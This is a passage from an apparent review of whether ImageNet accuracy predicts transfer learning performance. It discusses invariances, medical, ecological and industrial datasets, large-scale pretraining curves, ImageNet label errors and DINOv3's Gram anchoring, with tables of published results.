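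A preference built into the architecture may survive fine-tuning better than one learned in training. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that networks trained to withstand corrupted ImageNet images lost this robustness when fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. In object detection, an ordinary Swin Transformer, which is designed for such tasks, passed on more robustness than convolutional networks trained to be robust. These results concern accuracy on corrupted images, so they don't show which architecture transfers better on clean ones.

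### What the new task can ignore

A network is invariant to a change t if its features for t(x) are the same as for x. The results on CIFAR and pets suggest that an invariance helps transfer when t never affects the right answer on the new task, because the new classifier doesn't have to learn from its own examples to disregard t. It hurts when t does affect the answer, because the features are then missing information the classifier needs.

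Ordinary datasets rarely record how one picture differs from another, so Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi built their own for *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024). They pasted 61 cut-out objects onto nature photographs and altered them in up to 18 ways, such as rotating them, blurring them or changing their colours. They trained pairs of networks on 30 objects, then fitted a new last layer to each network for other objects. One network in each pair was trained on images with the same three kinds of alteration as the new task, and the other on images with three different kinds.

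Both networks did about equally well on their original tasks, but the one with the matching invariances transferred better in every comparison. On these artificial pictures, matching the invariances generally had a larger effect than changing the architecture or increasing the training set from 1,000 to 500,000 pictures. When Speicher and colleagues repeated the test with CIFAR photographs, the effect was about as large as that of changing the architecture, and similar to or smaller than that of adding training pictures.

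In another of their experiments, learning to ignore irrelevant objects made a network better at classifying photographs but much worse at identifying the objects. They pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 photographs, so the objects gave no clue to the CIFAR class. A network trained on plain photographs classified photographs with pasted objects with 89% accuracy, and a new last layer could name the pasted object 56% of the time. A network trained to name the CIFAR class with the objects present reached 97% on the first task but only 15% on the second, where guessing would give 10%.

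These experiments support the rule well for small images and frozen features. With fine-tuning, the right invariances still helped when there was little new data, but they helped less as the data grew. The rule is harder to apply to real photographs because nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which differences between images matter for a given dataset. For example, finding the best ε for a new task still requires trying several values.

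Different tasks can also need opposite inductive biases. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet without labels, by training them to match altered copies of the same picture. The network trained with only crops and mirror images kept more information about colour and did better on recognition tasks. The one trained with only blurring and colour changes kept more information about position and did better at estimating an object's pose. The usual mixture of all these changes worked well for recognition and poorly for pose. Combining the features of the two specialised networks worked well for both kinds of task.

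## Does the relation hold for images that were not collected from the web?

Fine-tuned accuracy closely follows ImageNet accuracy on the 12 standard test sets, which were all collected from the web. Many practical tasks use other images, such as X-rays, satellite images or photographs from automatic cameras in the wild. Fang and colleagues tested six such datasets and found that architectures newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no improvement on four of them.

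### Six datasets collected for a purpose

Four of the six datasets come from popular competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post practical problems and competitors submit solutions. The table describes all six, and its last two columns show how closely results on each dataset follow ImageNet accuracy among the 14 networks that score above 70% on ImageNet.

| Pictures | Classes | Training images | Measure | Correlation | Slope |
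|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein microscopy | 28 | 22,582 | Macro F1 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Animals in camera traps | 15 | 14,071 | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Skin lesions | 2 | 46,372 | AUC | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaves | 5 | 17,118 | Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Retinal scans | 5 | 2,930 | Weighted kappa | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 21,600 | Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Plain accuracy doesn't suit every task. Only 8.8% of the skin lesions are melanomas, so a classifier that labelled every lesion harmless would be right 91% of the time. AUC avoids this problem because it measures the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Macro F1 combines the share of a class's images that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, then averages over classes so that rare proteins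 count as much as common ones. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the clinicians' grades beyond what chance would give, and a mistake of two grades counts four times as much as a mistake of one.

Fang and colleagues downloaded 19 pretrained networks, including three vision transformers, with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% (AlexNet) to 83.4% (EfficientNet B4). They fine-tuned each network on each dataset with 60 combinations of optimiser, schedule, learning rate and weight decay, and reported the best result.

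Across the whole range, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better. From AlexNet to VGG-16, macro F1 on proteins rises from 0.38 to 0.68, and accuracy on cassava leaves rises from 82.6% to 88.5%. Above 70% ImageNet accuracy, most of this improvement stops. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the new task for each point gained on ImageNet, with all measures on a scale of 0 to 100. Ten more points on ImageNet go with about three more points on proteins, one on camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four datasets.

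The 14 networks score between 71.6% and 83.4% on ImageNet. This range is wider than in the matched comparison on web photographs, so a narrow range of accuracies can't explain these low correlations.

The individual correlations are imprecise, though. With 14 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, and none of the six does. The 95% confidence interval for the protein result runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, which is consistent with a moderate relation but not with one as strong as that for the web photographs.

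The slope for proteins also depends heavily on the three transformers, which did badly there. One of them, DeiT-tiny, has one of the lowest ImageNet accuracies of the 14 and the lowest protein score. Recalculating from the published scores without the transformers lowers the slope from 0.29 to about 0.12. On camera traps, the newer ConvNeXt-tiny is the best of the 19 at 78.5%. But VGG-16 (75.9%) beats EfficientNet B4 (73.5%) there, even though B4 is ten points better on ImageNet.

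### Near the ceiling or failing to transfer?

EuroSAT is so easy that better networks have little room to improve, which can produce a flat line even if their features are better. Every network above 60% on ImageNet classifies more than 98.5% of the satellite images correctly, and most exceed 99%. Among the 14 better networks, the best and worst differ by 0.6 points, or about 31 of the 5,400 test images. EuroSAT results are therefore weak evidence about whether architectures transfer to satellite images in general.

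The retinal scans are different because other changes still improved results. Kaggle scores submissions on images whose labels competitors can't see. The winning entry, which combined several networks and used 88,702 extra images from an earlier competition, reached a kappa of 0.936. Fang and colleagues submitted their own networks to the same test. Stronger augmentation alone raised ResNet-50's best score from 0.867 to 0.900. With larger images, stronger augmentation and the extra data, ResNet-50 and Inception-ResNet v2 both scored 0.896 and ResNet-152 scored 0.890. Better ImageNet architectures gave no gain, even though a single Inception-ResNet v2 from the winning entry had reached 0.927 with further changes to its training.

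Single models also have some room to improve on the cassava leaf dataset. The winner of that competition reported 89.5% accuracy for EfficientNet B4 and 89.4% for a much smaller MobileNet, while an ensemble of these two and a vision transformer reached 91.3%.

For skin lesions, ImageNet accuracy predicts plain accuracy better than it predicts AUC, but AUC is the better measure for such a rare condition.

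### Which differences between the datasets matter?

The practical datasets that Fang and colleagues used have only 2 to 28 classes, but this probably doesn't explain why their results differ from those on web photographs. When they fine-tuned the same networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy followed ImageNet accuracy closely. This result also makes it unlikely that the downloaded weights, which came from many different training recipes, obscured the relation.

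Dataset size doesn't separate the two groups either, since the training sets in both range from a few thousand images to tens of thousands. Parameter count was also a poor predictor over all 19 networks, although the two VGG networks, which are among the largest, did better on several datasets than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest.

The paper's preferred explanation is that the practical datasets differ from web images. A large enough network trained on enough web images should do well on any test set drawn from the web, but its training data may not resemble microscope slides. In support, the paper reports that the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from ImageNet averages about 185 for the six practical datasets and 104 for the 12 web datasets.

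Within the groups, distance from ImageNet fits the results much less well. Of the six datasets not collected from the web, proteins are the furthest from ImageNet, at 231, but have the steepest slope, while satellite images are the closest, at 152, and have a slope of zero. Aircraft photographs from the web, at 183, are further away than camera traps, cassava leaves and satellite images, but ImageNet accuracy still predicts fine-tuned accuracy on aircraft moderately well. Fang and colleagues describe FID, the distance measure used here, as only a proxy. There is good evidence that the web datasets behave differently as a group, but the evidence that distance is the reason is weak.

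The practical datasets do have something in common that ImageNet accuracy misses. To show this, Fang and colleagues tried to predict each network's result on one dataset from its ImageNet accuracy, from its average result on the other five datasets, or from both. An F-test checks whether adding a second predictor explains more than chance would:

F = (R²_both − R²_one) / ((1 − R²_both) / 16)

Here R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains, and 16 is the number of networks minus the three fitted quantities. For retinal scans, after a correction for the number of predictors, ImageNet accuracy alone explains 34% of the variation and both predictors together explain 76%. This gives an F of 31, far above the 4.5 needed for significance.

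Adding a network's average performance on the other datasets as a predictor alongside ImageNet accuracy significantly improved the prediction for every dataset except EuroSAT. Adding ImageNet accuracy to a prediction based on that average helped only for retinal scans and skin lesions. A network's results on camera traps, leaves and proteins are therefore a better guide to an unfamiliar practical dataset than its ImageNet score, although 19 networks and six datasets are a small basis for a general rule.

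### Augmentation and other pretraining data

Changes other than architecture can also raise ImageNet accuracy without helping elsewhere. Fang and colleagues compared three ResNet-50s, each pretrained with a different kind of augmentation: simple crops and flips, AugMix (which blends several altered versions of a picture), or RandAugment (which applies randomly chosen alterations). They fine-tuned each model with each of the three kinds separately. The table averages the published scores over the fine-tuning methods.

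| Pretraining augmentation | ImageNet (%) | Camera traps (%) | Retinal scans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 76.1 | 72.6 | 0.922 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 71.9 | 0.920 |
| RandAugment | 78.8 | 73.4 | 0.923 |

Both methods raised ImageNet accuracy, but only RandAugment helped on the new tasks, and its benefit was small. The gain on retinal scans was under 0.001, which is well within chance for 732 test images, so the evidence that it helps comes almost entirely from camera traps. Using RandAugment during fine-tuning helped more consistently, improving five of the six combinations of network and dataset, though it did little for two transformers in the same experiment.

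Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP networks, which were trained to match web pictures with their captions. The largest, with an input size of 336 pixels, beat all 19 ImageNet networks on all six datasets. It reached 83.2% on camera traps, nearly five points above the best ImageNet network.

That network differs in size and resolution as well as pretraining data, so comparisons within one architecture are more informative. CLIP pretraining improved both ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 transformer on camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves, but made both worse on retinal scans. On skin lesions, it lowered ResNet-50's AUC from 0.952 to 0.935 and slightly raised the transformer's. Pretraining on more varied web images can help with images from other sources, but the benefit depends on the task.

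### Earlier findings on medical images

Doctors often diagnose disease from small local details, such as red dots in the retina or white patches in a lung, while most ImageNet photographs have one large subject. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether ImageNet networks suit such tasks. It compared ResNet-50 and Inception v3 with four small convolutional networks designed for the study, called CBR, on about 250,000 retinal photographs. The task was to detect diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist. ImageNet accuracy here is top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correctly classified if any of the network's five best guesses is right.

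| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet, five guesses (%) | AUC from scratch | AUC with ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 22.9 | 93.9 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 0.964 | 0.967 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 77.5 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 75.1 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 73.5 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 | 67.6 | 0.957 | 0.958 |

Raghu and colleagues conclude that ImageNet performance does not predict medical performance. Their retinal results support a weaker claim, because networks that do better on ImageNet never do worse on retinal images and usually do slightly better. A rise of 26 points on ImageNet goes with a rise of only 0.009 in AUC. On chest X-rays, the networks do not rank in the same order as on ImageNet. Averaged over five conditions, ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights has an AUC of 0.832, and all four small networks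 score slightly higher.

The small effect of pretraining helps explain why ImageNet accuracy matters so little here. With only 5,000 retinal images, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's AUC from 0.922 to 0.946, but CBR-LargeT's only from 0.936 to 0.939. Part of ResNet-50's gain doesn't come from learned features. Raghu and colleagues gave each layer random weights with the same mean and variance as its pretrained weights, which keeps their scale but destroys the features. With 10,000 images, this raised the AUC from 0.933 to 0.944, compared with 0.948 for full pretraining.

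*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) trained 16 ImageNet architectures on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and averaged each one's AUC over six diagnostic tasks. The rank correlation between this average and ImageNet accuracy was 0.06 for networks that started from pretrained weights and 0.08 for those trained from scratch.

The result for networks trained from scratch is more convincing than the result for pretrained networks. All 16 pretrained networks scored between 0.853 and 0.866, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.013, so much of their ranking may be noise. Networks trained from scratch scored between 0.814 and 0.866, and the best was significantly better than the worst. Larger architectures tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.79), but architectures with higher ImageNet accuracy did not. All networks used the same learning rate, which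 may have suited some better than others.

The choice of architecture family mattered more than model size within a family. DenseNets, ResNets and Inception networks typically beat EfficientNets and MobileNets, whose designs came partly from automated searches for high ImageNet accuracy. Ke and colleagues suggest that these searches overfitted to ImageNet-like pictures.

Pretraining still helped, adding about 0.016 to the AUC on average. It added 0.040 for MobileNet v2, one of the smallest networks, and nothing for Inception v4. Raghu and colleagues had tested ResNet-50 and Inception v3, two of the four networks for which Ke and colleagues also found no benefit. So ImageNet weights can be useful for chest X-rays even though the ImageNet score doesn't help choose among them.

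### Medical studies from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly agree that pretraining helps and that bigger or newer networks do not reliably help more. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, trained 12 or 13 configurations on each of four tasks with retinal images. Pretrained networks beat those trained from scratch by 5 to 18 percentage points on average. The two groups included partly different architectures, but matched pairs also show large gains. For example, ImageNet weights raised a vision transformer from 88.0% to 96.9% on scans of the layers of the retina.

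Compact networks with about 28 million weights did best on three of the four tasks. RETFound, which has 303 million weights and was trained on retinal images, did best only at grading diabetic eye disease, where it scored 71.2%. The best compact networks scored above 97% on two of the other tasks, so there was little room for a specialised network to improve on them.

Pretraining on closely related medical images doesn't necessarily work better than pretraining on ImageNet. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) compares networks on dental X-rays. Four architectures that started from ImageNet weights reached macro F1 scores between 0.971 and 0.979, which are too close to rank. DenseNet-121, one of the four, scored 0.979 with ImageNet weights but 0.937 when it started from chest X-ray weights.

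Whether a newer architecture helps also depends on the medical dataset. In *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (2025), VGG-16 with all its weights trained scores 66.0% on small retinal images, ahead of EfficientNet B4 (63.6%) and a vision transformer (63.2%). The order reverses on images of tissue cells, where VGG-16 scores 71.1%, EfficientNet B4 75.6% and the transformer 75.9%.

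Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, tested a much larger source of natural images. DINOv3 is a family of networks whose training used about 1.7 billion pictures and no labels. With the backbone frozen, its features did well on some medical images and failed on others:

- **Chest X-rays.** For 14 conditions, the largest version tested reached an AUC of 0.787, against 0.777 for BiomedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text.
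- **CT scans.** The medium version reached 0.798, against 0.731 for CT-CLIP, which had trained on CT scans.
- **Pathology slides.** In detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, the small version reached 0.840. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 got 0.842, and UNI, a pathology network, got 0.965.
- **Electron microscopy and PET.** DINOv3 did very badly at outlining neurons and tumours.

Larger versions did not reliably do better. On the pathology slides, the medium version scored 0.805, below the small one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the features capture anatomical shape, which helps with X-rays and CT, but miss the fine texture of neurons and the metabolic activity that PET records.

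Judging backbones only by frozen features from the last layer may make some look worse than they are. *DDxBasis* (2026) compares four backbones on several medical datasets. MedSigLIP, which was trained on medical images, gives the best last-layer probe on every dataset, and the gap between the best and worst backbones ranges from 9 to 27 points. When the classifier uses many layers, the gap shrinks to between 0.4 and 8 points, and DINOv3 matches or beats MedSigLIP on four datasets. Some networks evidently encode useful medical information that is hard to extract from their last layer alone.

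### Ecology

*BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) is a larger test of frozen features, covering 46 pretrained networks and nine ecological tasks, including identifying plankton in microscope images, recognising individual beluga whales and classifying animal behaviour in drone videos. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average score, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.55. Among networks above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation fell to 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.65.

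Stevens uses the formula (1 − ρ)/2 to convert the correlation of 0.42 into a chance of about 30% of picking the worse of two networks. That formula is correct for Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs in the right and wrong order, but ρ here is Spearman's. If the scores are normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.42 means that about 36% of pairs are in the wrong order.

ImageNet accuracy still helps somewhat in predicting performance on the ecological tasks. Among the best networks of each family, SigLIP 2, trained on web pictures and text, has both the highest ImageNet accuracy (88.9%) and the highest average on the ecological tasks (43.5). But BioCLIP 2, which specialises in living things, matches DINOv2's average of 41.7 with an ImageNet accuracy almost seven points lower. The networks differ in pretraining data as well as design, so the weak correlation is not evidence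 about architecture alone.

### Industrial inspection

Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, compared two sets of weights for the same network, ConvNeXt-T, a compact version of ConvNeXt. One set came from ordinary ImageNet classification and the other from training the network to imitate DINOv3. They tested both on outlining defects on steel surfaces and rubber rings, outlining aircraft in aerial images, and locating defects in X-rays of metal castings. All scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the predicted regions match the true ones.

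| Weights | Backbone | Steel | Rubber rings | Aerial images | Casting X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Frozen | 62.0 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 21.3 |
| DINOv3 | Frozen | 62.4 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned | 63.0 | 73.3 | 82.9 | 29.7 |
| DINOv3 | Fine-tuned | 64.0 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned | 63.3 | 73.9 | 78.4 | 24.4 |

On the three sets of colour images, DINOv3 has no clear advantage over ImageNet weights with a frozen backbone but is better after fine-tuning. On X-rays, ImageNet weights are better in both settings, and by a very large margin with a frozen backbone. Pretraining on far more web pictures therefore didn't make the features more useful for every kind of image.

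The last row compares architectures with ImageNet weights. ConvNeXt-T is about six points more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50. After fine-tuning, it is 4.5 points better on aerial images and 5.3 better on X-rays, but slightly worse on steel and rubber rings. Gharbage and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the rubber rings have only 39 validation images, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

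### Matching the pretraining objective to the task

Transfer results also vary when pretraining and the new task use the same kind of image, so distance between kinds of image can't explain every difference. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, studied two networks pretrained on prostate MRI. ProFound learned from about 5,000 examinations by filling in hidden parts of the images. ProViCNet learned from 4,401 patients by comparing patches of images, guided by biopsy-confirmed lesions.

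Huang and colleagues adapted both to five tasks and measured how much the features changed. If a and a′ are features before adaptation, and b and b′ are features afterwards, the measure is

MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 × average of k(a, b)

where k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²) is close to 1 for similar features and close to 0 for very different ones. MMD² is zero if the two sets of features have the same distribution.

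ProFound's features changed least when the task was to correct distorted images (0.006) and most when it was to grade suspected cancer (0.80). In correcting distortion, it improved on a network designed for the task by 20.7%. In grading, it scored only 0.634 with pretraining, against 0.620 when trained from scratch. ProViCNet's features, by contrast, changed least for outlining lesions (0.005) and much more for correcting distortion (0.78). For both networks, smaller changes went with larger improvements, with correlations stronger than −0.8.

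This supports the idea that a network transfers best to tasks resembling the one it trained on, even within a single kind of medical image. The evidence is limited to two networks and five tasks, with no ImageNet network for comparison. The measure also requires adapting the network first, so it can help explain a result but can't predict one. The paper describes ProFound's encoder as frozen during adaptation, so it is unclear how its features could have changed.

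## Does the relation hold for larger training sets and newer kinds of pretraining?

ImageNet has 1.28 million labelled photographs, while many newer networks learn from hundreds of millions of pictures that have other labels, captions or no labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) studied pretraining on much larger labelled collections. They found that accuracy on a new task rises with pretraining accuracy at first, then levels off, often well short of 100%.

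The study's results come from more than 4,800 networks that other researchers had trained for various purposes: 2,974 vision transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers (which also cut pictures into patches but combine them with simpler layers) and 249 ResNets. Some had learned from JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 303 million pictures in 18,000 classes, and others from ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes. Pretraining accuracy therefore means accuracy on one of these two datasets, and the usual 1,000-class ImageNet is one of the new tasks. The main test was a linear classifier on frozen features, trained on 1 to 25 pictures per class.

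### A curve with a floor

For each new task, Abnar and colleagues fitted the curve

e_DS = k · (e_US)^α + e_IR

Here e_US is the error rate (1 − accuracy) on the upstream (pretraining) task, and e_DS is the error rate on the downstream (new) task. The constants k and α set the height and shape of the curve. The last term, e_IR, is the error that would remain on the downstream task even if the network made no mistakes on the upstream task.

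Some invented values show how the curve levels off. With k = 0.8, α = 3 and e_IR = 0.1, a network with 20% pretraining accuracy has an error of 0.8 · 0.8³ + 0.1 = 0.51 on the new task, or 49% accuracy.

| Pretraining accuracy (%) | New-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49 |
| 30 | 63 |
| 40 | 73 |
| 50 | 80 |
| 60 | 85 |
| 100 | 90 |

Raising accuracy on the pretraining task from 20% to 30% adds almost 14 points on the new task, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 5. Kornblith and colleagues found a rising straight line in log odds for their 16 networks, which has no such floor on error. If that line continued, accuracy on the new task would approach 100% as ImageNet accuracy did.

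### Why the two studies disagree

Abnar and colleagues suspect that the relation looks straight for the 16 networks but curved for the larger collection mainly because the two cover different ranges of accuracy. The 16 networks lie within about nine points of each other on ImageNet, and a short piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight. The larger collection includes very weak networks as well as strong ones. The choice of scale doesn't explain the difference, because the relation in the larger collection is also curved in log odds.

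Kornblith and colleagues also trained all their networks with the same recipe, while the 4,800 networks differ in optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and many other settings. As a result, one network can be far more accurate than another on JFT and still do worse on a new task.

When Abnar and colleagues matched the training themselves, most of this scatter disappeared. They trained vision transformers with between 9 million and 324 million weights on between 2% and 100% of JFT, for 7, 14 or 21 passes. For each new task, results plotted against JFT accuracy fell on roughly one curve, whether the improvement came from a larger network, more pictures or longer training. This agrees with the comparison of 16 networks, except that the line bends early for aerial pictures of land use and microscope images of colorectal tissue. It stays almost straight when the new task is ImageNet.

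The two studies also summarise their results differently. Kornblith and colleagues averaged over 12 datasets and measured how closely the networks followed a line. Abnar and colleagues looked at each task separately and fitted the curve to the best new-task accuracy at each level of pretraining accuracy.

The upper edge joins the best networks with straight lines. Every point on such a line is achievable. For example, if one network scores 40% on JFT and 70% on the new task, and another scores 50% and 80%, tossing a coin for each picture to decide which network answers gives 45% and 75% on average. The edge doesn't depend on how many mediocre networks are in the collection. When curves were fitted to weaker networks to predict the results of stronger ones, those that used the edge had about a tenth of the error of those that used all the points.

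However, the best network for one task is often not the best for another, even at the same pretraining accuracy. The upper edges therefore show how well a network can do on each task with well-chosen settings, but no single network reaches all of them.

The evidence that performance levels off is stronger than the evidence for the height of the error floor. Several tasks stop improving within the range of the data, and Abnar and colleagues found similar behaviour when they fine-tuned all the weights on 19 tasks. But the highest pretraining accuracies in their fits are only about 50%, so estimating the error that would remain at 100% pretraining accuracy requires a long extrapolation.

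The error floor also depends on the number of labelled pictures, and more pictures usually lower it. A classifier trained on one picture per class will make mistakes even with excellent features. Abnar and colleagues use this dependence to argue that the floor doesn't come only from ambiguous labels in the new task. It also means the floor is not a fixed limit on what the features contain.

### Weight decay in the last layer

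Some training choices move pretraining accuracy and transfer accuracy in opposite directions. Abnar and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on JFT and varied only the weight decay in the classification layer. As weight decay increased, JFT accuracy rose and then fell. For most new tasks, the best weight decay was higher than it was for JFT, so networks with worse JFT accuracy had better frozen features for those tasks. Lowering the classification layer's learning rate had a similar effect on some tasks.

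Their explanation is that restricting the last layer makes the backbone do more to separate the classes. If the last layer's weights are half as large, the features have to differ twice as much to produce the same gap between two logits. As the weight decay increased, the weights in the upper layers of the backbone grew, and the correct class became easier to separate from the others at the penultimate layer but harder at the last layer. Transfer discards the last layer, so it keeps only what the network has learned in the backbone.

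On ImageNet, a stronger last-layer penalty had the opposite effect. In the comparison of nine objectives, it slightly raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy but made its frozen features worse for most new tasks. Class overlap could explain the difference. JFT's 18,000 classes probably include many of the new tasks' classes or close relatives, and tightly clustered features help when the classes are the same. Even in the ImageNet comparison, the stronger penalty slightly improved the linear probe on pets, where most breeds are also ImageNet classes.

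Two findings on JFT fit this explanation. The best weight decay was higher for tasks whose accuracy followed JFT accuracy more closely, and these are presumably the tasks most like JFT. The effect was also larger with 1 labelled picture per class than with 20, and tight clusters should help most when there are few labelled pictures.

But neither finding is a direct measure of overlap, since networks can rank in the same order on two tasks that share no classes. The experiments also used different networks. The JFT networks were transformers that made only seven passes through the data and could still have improved a lot with more training, while the ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 trained until it classified most of its training pictures correctly. The ImageNet probes were also trained on many more labelled pictures. Class overlap is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require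 removing a new task's classes from JFT and repeating the experiment.

### ImageNet accuracy in 2026

Top accuracy on ImageNet has almost stopped rising. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reported that the largest models scored above 90%. In May 2026, the highest score listed on Codesota's page of published results, *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), was 91.0%, for a fine-tuned version of CoCa, a model trained on images and text.

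Frozen features are almost as accurate. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.5% for a linear probe on a network trained with captions. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) presents a slightly lower figure, 89.3%, as a new record.

Label errors matter at this level. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong and that a third of the images need more than one label. Correcting the labels raises the accuracy of supervised networks by up to 1.2 points.

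*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the errors distort comparisons. On 625 of the classes, the supervised network EVA-02 scores 90.1% with the original labels, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model, scores 76.4%. On the 1,894 images for which annotators replaced the original label with a single different one, EVA-02 gets 27% right and GPT-4o gets 38%. Presumably EVA-02 has learned to repeat some of the labelling mistakes. A difference of half a point between two networks above 90% may therefore be unrelated to the quality of their features.

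### Classification and segmentation

Newer networks also learn in very different ways, so networks with similar ImageNet scores can still differ widely. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared their network with other leading ones, all with frozen backbones. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, on 12 smaller datasets of scenes, objects and textures (averaged), and on iNaturalist 2021, a large dataset of plant and animal species.

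The last column shows results for segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every part of a picture, on ADE20k, a dataset of everyday scenes. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the total area they cover, then averages over classes. It runs from 0 to 100.

| Network | Learned from | ImageNet (%) | 12 datasets (%) | Species (%) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
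|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1 | 93.7 | 82.7 | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 88.4 | 93.0 | 89.8 | 55.9 |
| AM-RADIO | Imitating other networks | 88.0 | 93.9 | 83.7 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 87.3 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 49.5 |
| Web-DINO | Pictures only | 85.9 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 42.7 |
| Franca | Pictures only | 84.8 | 87.7 | 70.6 | 46.3 |

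The relation still holds for classification. Across these seven networks, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of about 0.96 with average accuracy on the 12 datasets, though this falls to about 0.76 without the two weakest networks. Its correlation with the segmentation score is about zero. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy has the lowest segmentation score, 17 points below DINOv3.

Seven networks are a small sample, and they differ in size and training data as well as method. DINOv3's training data also included ImageNet's pictures, without their labels, and other pictures chosen for their similarity to existing datasets. Its advantage doesn't extend to every kind of image. On X-rays of metal castings, its frozen features did much worse than ordinary ImageNet features.

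### When longer training makes features worse

DINOv3 gives stronger evidence, because classification improved while segmentation got worse within a single training run. A vision transformer produces one list of features for each patch of a picture and another for the whole picture. DINOv3's training objective has one part that rewards the network for giving similar whole-picture outputs for different crops of the same picture, and another that rewards it for predicting the features of hidden patches.

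Siméoni and colleagues tracked a version with 7 billion weights over a million training steps. ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear probe on the whole-image features, rose throughout. But segmentation, measured with a linear layer on the patch features, got worse after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. A smaller network showed the same pattern less strongly.

The patch features had become less local. They grew more similar to the whole-picture features, and patches showing unrelated things began to have similar features. This does little harm when the task is to name the main object, but it makes the object's edges harder to find.

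To repair this, Siméoni and colleagues added a regulariser called Gram anchoring. They scale the features of each patch to length one and collect them as the rows of a matrix X. The product X Xᵀ is then a table of the cosine similarities between all pairs of patches in the picture. The added loss is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where S is the network in training, G is an earlier copy of it with better patch features, and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences over all pairs. The features themselves can still change as long as the pattern of similarities stays close to the earlier one.

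The best version of Gram anchoring raised the segmentation score on ADE20k from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered the depth-estimation error from 0.307 to 0.281, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Label smoothing has the opposite effect, slightly raising ImageNet accuracy but worsening results on other tasks.

It is less certain how well Gram anchoring works elsewhere. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compares versions of the method on two sizes of vision transformer. On the smaller one, using reference features from a DINO network made it much easier to match the same point across different views. On the larger one, matching did not consistently improve, although the deep layers kept more information about appearance.

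### Better features before the last layer

A test of a network's last layer can also miss good features in earlier layers. Perception Encoder is trained to match pictures with their captions, which rewards a good summary of the whole picture. Bolya and colleagues tested features from each of its layers on classification, question answering through a language model, and tasks that require locating things.

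Some middle layers did about as well as DINOv2 on localisation tasks and about as well as AIMv2, a network trained to write captions, on language tasks. Performance usually then dropped sharply towards the last layer. The drop was smaller for tasks that resembled the pretraining task, so it was smallest for classification.

When Bolya and colleagues connected the network to a language model, using layer 47 of 50 instead of the last layer raised the score on questions about documents and charts from 56.6 to 65.9. Captioning, which is closer to the original training task, got slightly worse, dropping from 116.7 to 115.7 on a scale that can exceed 100.

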